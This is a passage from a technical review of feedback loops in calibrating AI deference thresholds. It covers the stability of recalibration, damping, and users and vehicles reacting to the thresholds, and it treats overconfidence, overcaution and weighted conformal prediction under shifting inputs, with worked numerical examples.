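Suppose users react to deference by withdrawing easy tasks, so that h = λ. A system that never defers gets only easy tasks, and one that defers 40% of the time gets 40% hard tasks. There are now three stable thresholds. At λ = 0 the risk is 0.05, so the operator has no reason to defer. At λ = 0.180 the risk is exactly 0.10, but the gain is 2.7. At λ = 0.695 the risk is again 0.10, with a gain of 0.37.

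An operator who starts at 0.17 gets 0.153, then 0.099, then 0. One who starts at 0.19 gets 0.206, 0.246 and 0.325, and ends near 0.695. Humans end up handling none of the tasks in the first system and nearly 70% in the second, although the systems are identical except for a small difference in the initial setting. Sampling error in a single calibration could determine which outcome an operator gets.

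Both end points meet the error limit, but only λ = 0 is optimal. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the loss has enough curvature and the sensitivity is low, but that guarantee doesn't cover this example. An operator at 0.695 also can't reach 0 by small steps without breaking the limit, since every threshold between 0.180 and 0.695 has a risk above 0.10.

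A penalty can make a loop with positive gain settle, but it changes where the loop settles. Hardt adds a penalty of strength δ on large predictions. If the outcome contains β times the deployed prediction, each round then multiplies the error by β/(1 + δ), which falls below 1 for large enough δ, however strong the feedback. The model no longer settles at the original problem's stable point, although in the simplest case it keeps the right pattern across inputs and gets only the scale wrong. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that such penalties can remove the meaningful stable points altogether. The equivalent for a threshold would be to pull every update towards a fixed reference value. The loop would settle if the pull were strong enough, but usually at a threshold that lets errors exceed the limit or defers more than necessary.

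### Sudden responses

Everything so far assumes that users respond gradually, but people often act on cutoffs. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of public schools in Wisconsin that offered support to students whose predicted chance of graduating fell below a cutoff. Actual graduation rates jump at the cutoff.

If h jumps, there may be no stable threshold. Suppose a company tells its staff to stop sending most hard tasks once the assistant defers half the time or more, so that h is 0.6 below λ = 0.5 and 0.1 from there on. Recalibration then gives a threshold of 0.655 when λ is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so the threshold alternates between these two values. Damping with γ = 0.5 only narrows the range to between about 0.28 and 0.57. The obvious best choice is λ = 0.5 exactly, where the risk is 0.045, but recalibration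 can't stay there because the system would meet the limit without deferring on the easy tasks that arrive at that threshold.

Farina and Perdomo show that a learner can still get a kind of stability by randomising. They consider learners whose total loss grows hardly faster than that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Retraining on all past data, rather than only the latest, has this property if the loss has enough curvature. If the learner picks at random from all the models it has deployed, the mixture is approximately stable, meaning that no single model would have done noticeably better on average over the data those models produced. The proof needs no assumption about how people respond, so it covers both jumps in their responses and strong feedback.

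An operator can meet an error limit on average while exceeding it in more than half of the rounds. Suppose the company's operator calibrates on all past tasks together. The thresholds approach 0.5 from both sides. The risk is about 0.145 just below 0.5 and about 0.045 at or just above it. In the long run, about 55% of rounds use a threshold below 0.5, and the risk averages 0.10, which meets the limit. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would meet the limit in every round.

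A stable solution can also have a high loss. Farina and Perdomo cite earlier work with constructed cases in which the stable solutions have the highest loss of all.

### Users who respond slowly

Users may need weeks to notice that a system has become more cautious. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) models this kind of delay by letting new data depend on the previous data as well as on the deployed model. In one version, the data move a fraction s of the way each round towards the distribution the current model would eventually produce.

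In the threshold example, gradual adjustment by users has the same effect as damping. The error is multiplied by 1 − s(1 − g) each round, with s in place of γ. If the strongly reacting users make half of their adjustment per round, recalibration settles near 0.529, even though the operator makes the full adjustment every time.

But a slow response is easy to underestimate, because its effects accumulate. Brown and colleagues give an example in which each new outcome is 1 plus ε times the previous outcome plus ε times the deployed prediction. Each retraining step is 2ε times as large as the one before, so the process runs away once ε exceeds 0.5, even though any ε below 1 looks safe if judged by the prediction's immediate effect. At ε = 0.6, raising the prediction by one unit and holding it there raises the outcome by 0.6 at first, but by 1.5 in the end. Brown and colleagues' general condition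 for convergence is therefore stricter than the original one. In the notation used above, ε(1 + β/c) must be below 1.

Brown and colleagues also study a population of k equal groups, in which one group reacts to the current model, another to the previous one, and so on. Here retraining converges under the original condition, ε < c/β. The operator can retrain every round or wait k rounds for every group to catch up. They compared these two schedules in a simulation with three groups, each a copy of a dataset of 18,357 loan applicants who adjust their features to look more creditworthy. At the two weaker of three response strengths, waiting took fewer retrainings to converge. Retraining every round always took less time overall. At these strengths accuracy reached a high level long before the models stopped changing, so an operator who cares only about accuracy may not need full convergence.

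Waiting for users to react before recalibrating a deference threshold means running for several rounds at a setting that may break the error limit. But recalibrating sooner narrows the range of gains that damping can stabilize. If all users react exactly one round late, damping with γ = 0.5 works only for gains above −2, compared with −3 when users react promptly. Damping that was sufficient when the operator tested it may therefore become insufficient if users start responding more slowly.

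### Several systems with the same users

Users who stop giving hard tasks to one system may take them to another whose operator is also recalibrating. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) studied several learners that predict the same outcome and influence it, such as hedge funds whose trades move the price they are forecasting. In their setup, the outcome moves in the opposite direction to the predictions. The collective influence, L, is the sum of the learners' individual effects. Each learner adjusts its model in steps whose size depends on a learning rate.

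For a given L, sufficiently small learning rates lead all learners to the stable point, under some technical conditions. For any fixed learning rate that the learners share, a large enough L makes the process chaotic, meaning that there are uncountably many starting points for which the paths from any two repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate. Long-run prediction from an imprecisely known starting point is then hopeless. Since each added learner increases L, a group of learners can become chaotic even if each is cautious, but a single learner with enough influence can also make the process chaotic.

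One of their simulations has a single learner with L = 14, a learning rate of 0.05 and a stable value of 0.7. The learner's parameter jumped around irregularly throughout the 100 rounds, including when the learner estimated its updates from small samples. The damping formula explains the instability. Near the stable value, the learner behaves like an operator with a loop gain of −14 and a γ of 0.21, so each round multiplies the error by 1 − 0.21 × 15, or about −2.15. With that γ, errors shrink only if the loop gain is above about −8.5.

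Piliouras and Yu's proof covers one update rule for a regression problem. Deference thresholds may not become chaotic in the same way, but they can destabilise each other. Suppose two assistants share the same users, and every hard task that leaves one goes to the other. Raising one assistant's threshold by 0.1 lowers its own newly required threshold by 0.06 and raises the other's by 0.06. If both thresholds are 0.1 too high, the effects cancel, because hard tasks can only move between the two assistants. If one is 0.1 too high and the other 0.1 too low, they will be 0.12 off in the opposite directions after the next round, and the gap will keep growing by a fifth each round. Either operator, testing their own system alone, would measure a gain of −0.6 and conclude that recalibration was safe. If both damped their updates with γ = 0.5, the gap would shrink to a tenth of its size each round.

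Under an older convergence condition that Farina and Perdomo quote, the safe range narrows as learners are added. The square root of the sum of the learners' squared ρ values must be below 1, so if every learner has ρ = 0.4, the condition allows at most six learners. Farina and Perdomo's own guarantee does not depend on the number of learners or the strength of their influence, but it applies to a random draw from the learners' joint history. To use it, operators of separate systems would have to coordinate so that they all went back to the thresholds they had in the same randomly chosen round.

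## Does the loop make agents overconfident or overcautious?

The loop can make a threshold either overconfident or overcautious. A threshold λ is overconfident if it is too lax for the current inputs, meaning that it is below T(λ), the value that recalibrating on those inputs would give. It is overcautious if it is above T(λ). In the running example, a threshold is overconfident exactly when the realised risk exceeds the limit of 0.10. A system that hands over half its work can still be overconfident if the tasks it receives are hard enough.

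The loop can make agents overconfident or overcautious, depending mainly on whether more deference raises or lowers the share of hard tasks and whether the last recalibration raised or lowered λ.

### How cautious data lead to overconfidence

The argument for overconfidence starts with a cautious system. Users learn that it hands back difficult work and take that work elsewhere. The remaining tasks are easier, so the system makes fewer errors. The operator sees the improvement and relaxes the threshold. The difficult work then returns, and the system acts on more of it than the operator planned for.

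Suppose an operator pilots its system at λ = 0.231, and users respond by taking a little over half of their hard tasks elsewhere. The share of hard tasks, h, falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The system's error rate without deference falls from 0.13 to 0.09, which is within the limit, so recalibration sets λ to 0. But the system still gets 5% of easy tasks and 45% of hard tasks wrong. When the hard tasks come back, it makes 130 errors per 1,000 tasks instead of the 90 the operator expected.

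An operator who can sort tasks by difficulty could spot the problem before relaxing the threshold, because the error rate at each level of difficulty has not changed.

If the operator keeps recalibrating and users react promptly, the overconfidence lasts only one round. The next batch of tasks has h = 0.2 again, which returns λ to 0.231 and starts the alternation described earlier. So when every task gets a correct label, this mechanism makes the agent alternate between overconfidence and overcaution rather than drift steadily towards overconfidence. The overconfidence lasts only if something prevents the correction. The simplest case is an operator who calibrates once, at the end of a cautious pilot, and then leaves the threshold alone.

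### Users who leave after errors

Errors can drive hard tasks away too. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studied services that retrain on their remaining users. In one simulation, two equally large groups started with similar accuracy, and users left in proportion to the errors they met. Chance made one group slightly smaller. Retraining then favoured the larger group, and more of the smaller group left. After 500 rounds, the smaller group had almost vanished from the data. An equal split could persist if undisturbed, but small deviations from it grew.

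A system can lose its hard tasks in this way without any retraining. Suppose 20% of newcomers bring hard tasks, everyone sends one task per round, and anyone who gets a wrong answer leaves for good. If the system never defers, users with hard tasks stay for 2.2 rounds on average and users with easy ones for 20. In the long run, only 2.7% of tasks are hard, and the measured error rate is 6.1%, although the rate for newcomers is still 13%.

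By the definition above, the system is not overconfident here at λ = 0, since it meets its limit on the tasks it receives. But it does so because the people it failed have left. An operator who tracked newcomers separately would see how their results differ from those of the people who stayed.

When users with hard tasks leave a system, how much it matters depends on where they go. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) models users who move towards services that make fewer errors for them, while each service adapts to its current users. In the stable outcomes, each group of users ends up with a single service. Repeated retraining also works better with several services than with one. If users with hard tasks find a system or a person who handles those tasks well, a lax threshold on the easy tasks left behind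 does little harm.

Evidence from language models is mixed. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, repeatedly trained models on their own answers to maths problems. In some runs they also cut the share of hard problems every round, to imitate users who prefer asking easy ones. Accuracy fell with or without this change. The change slowed the decline for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which they attribute partly to the simpler mix, but sped it up for a model with 7 billion, perhaps because it got less training on hard problems. The researchers imposed the change themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that users would behave this way.

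### Users who keep the easy tasks

Users might instead do their easy tasks themselves and keep sending the hard ones. If a system often hands back two-minute jobs, it is quicker to do one than to ask, but hard tasks are still worth the trouble of asking.

Suppose h = 0.2 + 0.5λ. A system that never defers then receives 20% hard tasks, as before, and one that defers 60% of the time receives 50%. An operator who starts at λ = 0 gets the following sequence.

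| Round | λ in force | Share of hard tasks | Realised risk | λ these tasks would require |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.130 | 0.231 |
| 1 | 0.231 | 0.315 | 0.136 | 0.432 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 0.416 | 0.123 | 0.538 |
| 3 | 0.538 | 0.469 | 0.110 | 0.579 |
| 4 | 0.579 | 0.490 | 0.103 | 0.593 |

The threshold λ rises towards 0.6, where it is stable. Until it gets there, the system is overconfident in every round, even though it defers more each time, because the operator sets λ for the current mix of tasks and the new λ then makes that mix harder.

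At first, increasing λ raises the risk. Going from λ = 0 to 0.01 prevents 1.3 errors per 1,000 tasks because humans do 1% of the work, but the mix of tasks also gets harder, which adds about 2 errors. The risk peaks at 0.136 when λ is 0.175 and stays above its starting value of 0.130 until λ reaches 0.35. An operator who tried a little deference and measured the result might conclude that it doesn't work and abandon it, even though deferring more would lower the risk in this case.

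The error rate also doesn't show whether the number of errors has risen or fallen. At λ = 0.231, the share of hard tasks is 0.315 and the risk is 0.136, whether users withdrew easy tasks or added hard ones. If they withdrew easy tasks, the original 1,000 tasks have shrunk to 634 and the system makes 86 errors, down from 130. If they added hard tasks, the system now receives 1,169 tasks and makes 158 errors. An operator who cares about the harm done, and not only about the rate, needs to know how many tasks of each kind arrive.

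The same users can also make a system overcautious. If the operator starts with a very careful threshold of λ = 0.9, 65% of the tasks are hard, and recalibration lowers λ to 0.677 and then to 0.623. Each of these thresholds is stricter than necessary, because lowering λ brings easy tasks back.

### Two stable thresholds

Suppose users tolerate deferrals until the system defers half the time, then stop sending it most of their easy tasks, so that h jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 at λ = 0.5. Recalibrating from any threshold below 0.5 gives 0.231, and from any threshold above 0.5 gives 0.730. Both thresholds are stable and put the risk at exactly 0.10, but humans handle 231 of every 1,000 tasks at the lower threshold and 730 at the higher.

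Which of the two the system ends up with depends on its history. Suppose its threshold is 0.231 when an outside event, such as a new tax form, raises the share of hard tasks to 40% for a single round. Recalibrating on that round gives λ = 0.524. Because this is above 0.5, users start to keep their easy tasks, and the next recalibration gives 0.730. The threshold stays there even after the confusion about the tax form has passed.

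Neither threshold is overconfident or overcautious for the inputs it receives, so a check against current data would not show that the operator at 0.730 uses three times as much human work as necessary. The check would also make a much lower threshold look too risky. On the tasks that arrive at λ = 0.730, a threshold of 0.45 would have a risk of 0.204, twice the limit. But if the operator deployed it, the easy tasks would return and the risk would be 0.072. The operator could discover this only by trying a much lower threshold, perhaps with a small group of users first.

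### What fixes the direction

Recalibration chooses a threshold that suits the tasks the old threshold produced. Whether the new threshold is too lax or too strict depends on how the tasks change after the switch:

| | Recalibration raised λ | Recalibration lowered λ |
|---|---|---|
| More deference brings a harder mix | Overconfident | Overcautious |
| More deference brings an easier mix | Overcautious | Overconfident |

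The argument about cautious data corresponds to the bottom right cell and applies when an operator starts with a strict threshold and loosens it. An operator who adds deference to a system that used to act alone raises λ, and the same users would then make the new threshold overcautious.

The table assumes that the operator updates fully, users respond promptly and there are no outside changes. A damped update can leave λ too low in the bottom left cell simply because the operator hasn't yet moved far enough. Sampling error can hide or reverse the effect of a weak response.

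### Vehicles that react to each other's margins

Experiments with simulated vehicles have produced errors in both directions. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) studied vehicles that cross a circular area while avoiding one another. Each vehicle predicts the others' positions over the next second, in steps of a tenth of a second. A cautious vehicle also keeps a safety margin around each predicted position, and conformal prediction sets the size of the margin from past prediction errors. A larger margin makes a vehicle steer differently, the other vehicles react, and their new paths may be easier or harder to predict. The margin is analogous to the deference threshold, although no human takes over.

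Their algorithm repeats five steps:

1. Drive with the current margins, which are zero at the start.
2. Record a batch of 250 trips.
3. For each trip, and for each number of steps ahead, find the largest prediction error.
4. Take the quantile of these errors that matches the accepted error rate.
5. Move the margins most of the way towards the new values, using a damped update with γ of 0.8 or 0.9.

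The algorithm stops when the margins hardly change from one round to the next.

Binny and Dixit prove convergence under a condition similar to the one for retrained models. One constant limits how far the distribution of trips shifts, in earth mover's distance, per unit change in the margin. Another limits how much the calibrated margin changes per unit shift in that distribution. If their product, which plays the role of ρ, is below 1, the process converges to a single stable distribution.

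They argue that the constant for calibration is at most 1 under mild assumptions, but a quantile can be far more sensitive. Suppose the largest error is 0.2 on 85% of trips and 2 on the rest, so the 85% quantile is 0.2. If 1% of trips move from 0.2 to 2, the earth mover's distance is only 0.018, yet the quantile jumps to 2. The condition therefore requires errors to be spread fairly smoothly around the quantile. As Cherenson and Panagou (2026) note in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, the theorem also concerns where the process ends up, not coverage after each update. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) accounts for the intermediate updates by adding a margin for the shift each one causes.

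The experiments compared four methods. The first used no margins, and the second calibrated them once, from 1,000 trips recorded without margins. The third spread the same number of trips over four rounds of the algorithm, and the fourth also retrained the predictor in every round. A trip succeeded if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds and nobody collided. "Missed positions" are those that fell outside the predicted region.

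| Method | Collisions, two vehicles | Missed positions (15% allowed) | Success | Collisions, three vehicles | Missed positions (10% allowed) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margins | 43.0% | – | 57.0% | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
| One calibration | 0.0% | 0.3% | 90.5% | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Repeated calibration | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Repeated calibration and retraining | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97.0% | 0.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

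With two vehicles, the single calibration was overcautious. It missed 0.3% of positions when 15% was allowed, and the cautious vehicle took long detours or got stuck facing the other one. With three vehicles, the same procedure was overconfident and missed four times as many positions as allowed.

The paths suggest a reason. With two vehicles, only one kept a margin. The other had more room and strayed less from its planned route (0.08, down from 0.12), which probably made it easier to predict. With three vehicles, all kept margins and swerved around each other. The average deviation of the other vehicles rose from 0.23 to 0.72, so predictors trained on calmer traffic would have done worse. Binny and Dixit did not test this explanation, and the two set-ups also differed in the number of vehicles, the size of the area and the accepted error rate.

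The round-by-round results with two vehicles fit the bottom row of the table of directions. The first calibration raised the margins from zero, and only 0.2% of positions fell outside them. The second lowered the margins, and 16.6% of positions fell outside, slightly more than allowed, while collisions rose from 0% to 6.5%. About 12% of positions fell outside in the next two rounds, and collisions had fallen to 0.5% by the last one. The swings shrank, as they do in a loop with a gain between −1 and 0.

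Repeated calibration worked less well with three vehicles. The share of missed positions fell from 40.9% after the first round to 9.8% after the second, then rose to 11.9% after the third and was 11.0% after the fourth, a little over the limit. The algorithm's stopping rule ended the process there. When Binny and Dixit let it continue, the margins began to change again, and they concluded that the fixed point was unstable. The swings were larger with γ at 0.8 or 0.9 than at 0.2, as expected from a loop with a strongly negative gain, but the early overconfidence suggests a positive response. A single gain may not describe three vehicles that each have separate margins for ten steps ahead. A small change between two rounds does not prove that a loop has settled, because a process also slows down when it passes close to an unstable point.

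Missed positions are also only loosely related to accidents. With three vehicles, the single calibration missed 40.4% of positions, but only 2.3% of trips had collisions, far fewer than without margins. Retraining the predictor helped more than recalibration alone. With three vehicles, retraining raised the success rate from 87.5% to 97.0%, presumably because the predictor learned how vehicles with margins drive rather than just allowing for its own mistakes about them.

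### When the outcomes change too

In medicine, a warning that works can look like a false alarm because treatment prevents the predicted outcome. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If an operator recalibrated the model on the records of successfully treated patients, it would estimate lower risks and issue fewer warnings, so it could become overconfident even if the patients hadn't changed.

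*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulated this effect with a published model that uses health records. As more flagged patients received treatment and the treatment worked more often, the model's measured ability to tell high-risk from low-risk patients fell sharply, although the model was unchanged. For a deference system, the equivalent mistake would be logging a task as safe because a reviewer prevented the error. To avoid this, the operator has to record what the system would have done on its own, before the reviewer steps in.

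These loops arise when operators ignore the effect of their predictions. Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, examined what happens when an operator knows the effect and optimises for it. For a yes-or-no outcome with true probability P and a forecast F, the expected squared error is

(F − P)² + P(1 − P).

The second term explains why the best forecast in the earlier coin example was too high. An operator who can influence P gains by making the outcome more predictable.

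In one of their examples, a drug has a placebo effect, so a higher forecast raises the cure rate. Suppose the cure rate is initially 70% and the feedback strength, α, is 0.2. An operator who reports past results forecasts 70%, and 70% of patients recover. An operator who minimises the squared error forecasts 76.7%, and 71.3% recover. The error falls only from 0.210 to 0.207, but the forecast exaggerates the drug's effect by more than five percentage points. If α is 0.5 or more, the forecast that minimises the squared error is 100%.

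Negative feedback, as when drivers crowd onto a road that an app calls quiet, changes the comparison. Suppose road A would be the quieter one 70% of the time without the app's influence, and α is −0.2. A naive forecast of 70% lowers the true figure to 62%. The optimising operator's forecast of 61.4% lowers it only to 63.7%, so it is both more accurate and less disruptive. In the long run, however, repeated naive forecasts settle at 63.3% and lose their bias, while the optimised forecast keeps its bias.

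Tsoy and colleagues show that strong feedback can produce two end states or endless swings, even when the operator knows exactly how people respond. If people react with a delay and the feedback is strongly positive, the outcome settles at one of two values, depending on where it started. If the feedback is strongly negative, the best plan alternates between extreme forecasts, which would send traffic back and forth between the two roads. The analysis covers only yes-or-no outcomes and linear responses.

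An operator could exploit a deference threshold in a similar way. In the earlier company example, staff stop sending most hard tasks once the assistant defers half the time. At λ = 0.5 the risk was 0.045, but it would have been 0.145 if the staff had kept sending the same tasks. An operator rewarded for low measured risk would therefore have a reason to choose a threshold that drives hard tasks away, even if no one else can do them.

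### When the system supplies its own labels

Earlier research on feedback in training data held the inputs fixed and let the labels change. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) considered models that retrain on a growing dataset. Each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the latest model, as could happen if users of an image tagger posted its tags online.

Suppose a model can't distinguish between photographs of nurses and doctors, and two thirds of them show nurses. If it always gives the most likely answer, it labels them all as nurses, and the next model trains on data more skewed toward nurses. If it instead picks labels at random in the observed proportions, those proportions stay the same. Taori and Hashimoto prove that if each round adds m examples labeled by people and k labeled by the model, and training never adds more than δ to the bias in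 the data, the total added bias stays below δ(m + k)/m over any number of rounds. When the model provides 80% of the new labels, this bound is 5δ.

In their experiments, an image classifier's bias towards one over-represented class grew by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds when 80% of the labels came from the model. Its accuracy rose by 1.6 points over the same rounds because the dataset was growing, so an operator who watched only accuracy would have missed the bias. The bias grew much faster in a model that labelled people in photographs. For activities where 70% of the people in the data were women, it predicted women 90% of the time at first and 97% of the time after 16 rounds.

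Using the system's own answers as labels pushes a deference threshold towards overconfidence, however users respond. If the operator checks a random 20% of tasks and assumes the system's answer is correct on the other 80%, a true error rate of 13% looks like 2.6%. A threshold recalibrated on these labels no longer makes the system defer. Calibrating only on the randomly checked tasks removes this bias but leaves a smaller sample.

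## Can old calibration data be reweighted to match the new inputs?

Old calibration data can be reweighted if the operator knows how the mix of tasks has changed and the old data contain enough tasks of every kind. If hard tasks have become more common, the operator gives old hard tasks more weight and old easy tasks less. Reweighting corrects the calibration for inputs that have already arrived, but it can't predict how users will respond to the next threshold. The methods that handle feedback rely on a program that chooses the next inputs with known probabilities.

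### Weighting the old tasks

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard method. It gives each old task with input x a weight w(x), the probability (or density) of x among the new inputs divided by that among the old ones. The method assumes covariate shift, which means the relation between input and correct answer must stay the same.

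Suppose the calibration data contain 80 easy and 20 hard tasks, with the running example's error rates, and the new tasks are 40% easy and 60% hard. Each easy task then gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and each hard task gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3.

| | Old tasks | Errors | Weight | Weighted tasks | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 4 | 0.5 | 40 | 2 |
| Hard | 20 | 9 | 3 | 60 | 27 |
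| Total | 100 | 13 | | 100 | 29 |

The estimated error rate without deference rises from 0.13 to 0.29, which is the true rate for the new mix. To meet a limit of 0.10, the operator needs a threshold λ of 0.655.

As in the unweighted methods, the operator must allow for the new task by assuming the worst about it, but here the new task counts with its own weight. A new hard task makes up 3/103 of the total, or 2.9%, and a new easy task makes up 0.5/100.5, or 0.5%. To build a prediction set, the operator sorts the old scores and adds up their shares of the total weight until they reach 90%, then uses the score at that point as the cutoff. If the new task's share exceeds 10%, the old scores' shares never add up to 90%, and the set must include every possible answer. A system that acts only when the set contains a single answer would then defer.

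The same allowance works for a deference threshold. Since one threshold has to suit every new task, the operator uses the larger weight and requires

(29(1 − λ) + 3) / 103 ≤ 0.10,

which gives λ = 0.748. With 100 fresh tasks from the new mix and the same number of errors, λ = 0.686 would be enough.

If the new task were shuffled in with the 100 old ones, the probability that any given task was the new one would be proportional to its weight. A task three times as common among the new inputs as among the old is three times as likely to be the new one as a task equally common in both. This is why the weighted old scores behave like scores from the new population.

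Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They created a shift by sampling some test measurements more often than others, so they knew the exact weights. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, prediction intervals with a 90% target had an average coverage of 90.2% without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting brought average coverage back to 90.8%, but coverage varied more from one split to the next.

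### How much information remains

Coverage varies more because a few heavily weighted tasks largely determine the result. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the example it is

100² / (80 × 0.5² + 20 × 3²) = 10,000 / 200 = 50.

The 100 old tasks therefore give about as much information as 50 fresh ones. The standard error of the reweighted error rate is 0.067, mostly because that rate depends on only 20 hard tasks. With 100 fresh tasks, the standard error would be 0.045.

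If the old data had contained one hard task and 99 easy ones, the hard task would get a weight of 60 and the effective sample size would be below 3. A new hard task would make up 37.5% of the total weight, so the operator could guarantee the 10% limit only by deferring everything. If the old data contained no hard tasks at all, reweighting could not make up for their absence. This is a serious problem when a system has deferred so often that people stopped sending it hard tasks, since an operator who wants to relax the threshold needs to know about those tasks.

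Like the unweighted guarantee, the weighted one holds only on average over possible calibration sets. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, studies coverage for the one set an operator has. However the operator chooses the cutoff, coverage will in some cases miss its target by an amount that depends on the average squared weight. In the example this average is 2, so 100 tasks again count as 50.

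For the usual weighted cutoff, Pournaderi gives a guarantee that depends mainly on the most heavily weighted share of the new population, where that share equals the allowed error rate. With a 10% limit, that share of the example consists entirely of hard tasks with a weight of 3, so the 100 old tasks may be worth only 33. The guarantee is better when the heavy weights fall on a rare group. In one of Pournaderi's examples, a group that grows from 0.05% of the old population to 1% of the new one gets a weight of about 21. A bound based on the largest weight would divide the sample size by 21. With a 5% error rate, the new bound divides it by only about 5, because the group is too small to account for all the allowed errors.

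These guarantees need a safety margin, which can use up the whole error limit when there is little data. If weights go up to 4 and the operator wants 95% confidence that the error rate stays within 5%, then under one of Pournaderi's simpler bounds the operator needs at least 1,100 calibration tasks to get anything other than a set containing every answer.

The weights may also be wrong. Pournaderi cites a result by Lei and Candès showing that coverage then falls by at most half the average difference between the estimated and true weights. If the operator in the example thinks that 50% of new tasks are hard when 60% are, coverage could fall by up to 10 percentage points. The effect on the deference threshold is smaller. The operator estimates an error rate of 0.25 and sets λ to 0.6, which gives a risk of 0.116.

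### What reweighting changes in the loop

An operator can estimate the weights from new, unlabeled tasks if it is possible to tell which tasks are hard. This saves time when checking answers takes weeks. Apart from sampling error, the resulting threshold is the same T(λ) that the operator would get by waiting for the new labels, so reweighting to the current inputs doesn't change the stable thresholds or the loop gain. If users react so strongly that recalibration alternates between two thresholds, reweighting only makes it alternate sooner.

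To anticipate how users will respond, the operator would have to reweight the old tasks for each candidate threshold, using the task mix that threshold would produce. In the earlier example of users who keep their easy tasks, the share of hard tasks is h = 0.2 + 0.5λ. An operator who knew this could evaluate λ = 0.6 before deploying it, give easy and hard tasks weights of 0.625 and 2.5, and find a risk of exactly 0.10. Repeated recalibration approached the same threshold through several rounds in which the risk was above the limit.

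If the operator knows the function h(λ), old data are enough to find a stable threshold immediately. Otherwise, the operator has weights only for thresholds already tried.

### When the calibration data affect the next inputs

Even an operator who knows h(λ) can't apply the ordinary weights and keep the exact guarantee, because the proof for those weights assumes that the new task is independent of the calibration data. In the loop, the calibration data determine the threshold, which affects what users send.

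Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, named this situation feedback covariate shift and defined it in three steps:

1. The labelled data Z consist of n independent tasks, with inputs from a distribution P and correct answers from P(Y | X).
2. Z determines a new input distribution, P̃(Z).
3. The next input comes from P̃(Z), and its correct answer comes from the same P(Y | X) as before.

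P̃ can depend on the data Z in any way, even abruptly, as long as the order of the tasks doesn't matter. In a deference system, Z determines the threshold λ(Z), and P̃(Z) is the distribution of inputs that users send at that threshold.

The weight for old task i depends on what would have happened if it had come last among the 101 shuffled tasks. The actual new task would have taken its place in the calibration data, and the operator might then have chosen a different threshold, which would have led users to send a different mix. The correct weight for task i is therefore its probability under the mix that this altered dataset would have produced, divided by its probability under P. The altered dataset includes the new task's answer, which is unknown, so the method tries every candidate answer, recomputes all the weights for each one, and keeps the candidates whose scores are not too high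 compared with the weighted scores of the other tasks.

Suppose there are 100 calibration tasks with 13 errors, and users respond according to h = 0.2 + 0.5λ. Ignoring the finite-sample allowance, the operator sets λ to 0.231, so h becomes 0.315 and the ordinary weight for a hard task is 0.315/0.2 = 1.58. If the new task replaced an old one, and a correct answer took the place of an error, 12 errors would remain, λ would be 0.167, and the weight would be 1.42. If an error took the place of a correct answer, there would be 14 errors and the weight would be 1.71.

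With 1,000 calibration tasks and 130 errors, the same swaps would change the weight only to 1.56 or 1.59. For a threshold set on a large sample, this correction is much smaller than the error an operator could make by misjudging how users respond. But a single task can still matter a lot if the threshold is near a point where users abruptly change their behaviour.

Fannjiang and colleagues also show that splitting the data can avoid the complication. One part trains a model, which determines the next inputs, and the other part calibrates the prediction sets. Given the trained model, the calibration data and the new inputs are independent, so the ordinary weights are valid again. But this works only if the calibration result doesn't change the inputs. An operator could set λ using one batch and check its risk on a second, provided the new mix of inputs is known. If the operator then changes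 λ because of the check, users may respond to the change, which would make the inputs depend on the calibration data again.

### Designed proteins

Fannjiang and colleagues experimented with a program that designs proteins. The program trains a model to predict how brightly a protein glows, then proposes new proteins, favouring those with high predictions. They used a dataset in which other scientists had measured all 8,192 combinations of 13 changes to a fluorescent protein, so the brightness of every proposed protein was already known. They trained the model on 96, 192 or 384 proteins and ran 2,000 trials for each setting.

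For blue fluorescence, coverage was at most 92.4% against a target of 90%, so the intervals were only slightly wider than necessary. But with few training proteins and a strong preference for high predictions, many intervals covered the whole range of possible brightness, which made them correct but uninformative to the designer.

Ordinary weights have no guarantee here, but in these experiments they tended to make the intervals too wide. The difference between the methods shrank with more training data and with a weaker preference for high predictions. Fannjiang and colleagues suggest ordinary weights as an approximation that takes less computation when changing one data point has little effect on the next inputs.

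In a second experiment, the program designed parts of the protein shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The researchers had more than 8.5 million labelled sequences, enough to split the data. Coverage stayed close to 90%, but at the most aggressive setting, over 17% of the designed sequences got an infinitely wide interval. A deference system would send cases like these to a human, so a large shift away from the old data would show up as extra work for reviewers.

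### Many rounds of feedback

The three-step definition covers only the first round of the loop, because it assumes that all the old tasks came from one fixed distribution. After several rounds, the data consists of tasks that arrived under different thresholds, and each threshold depended on earlier tasks.

Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) extend the method to this case in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*. They consider every order in which the tasks could have arrived. The weight of task i is the total probability of the orders that put it last, divided by the total probability of all orders. With these weights, a prediction set has the required coverage for any joint distribution with a known density.

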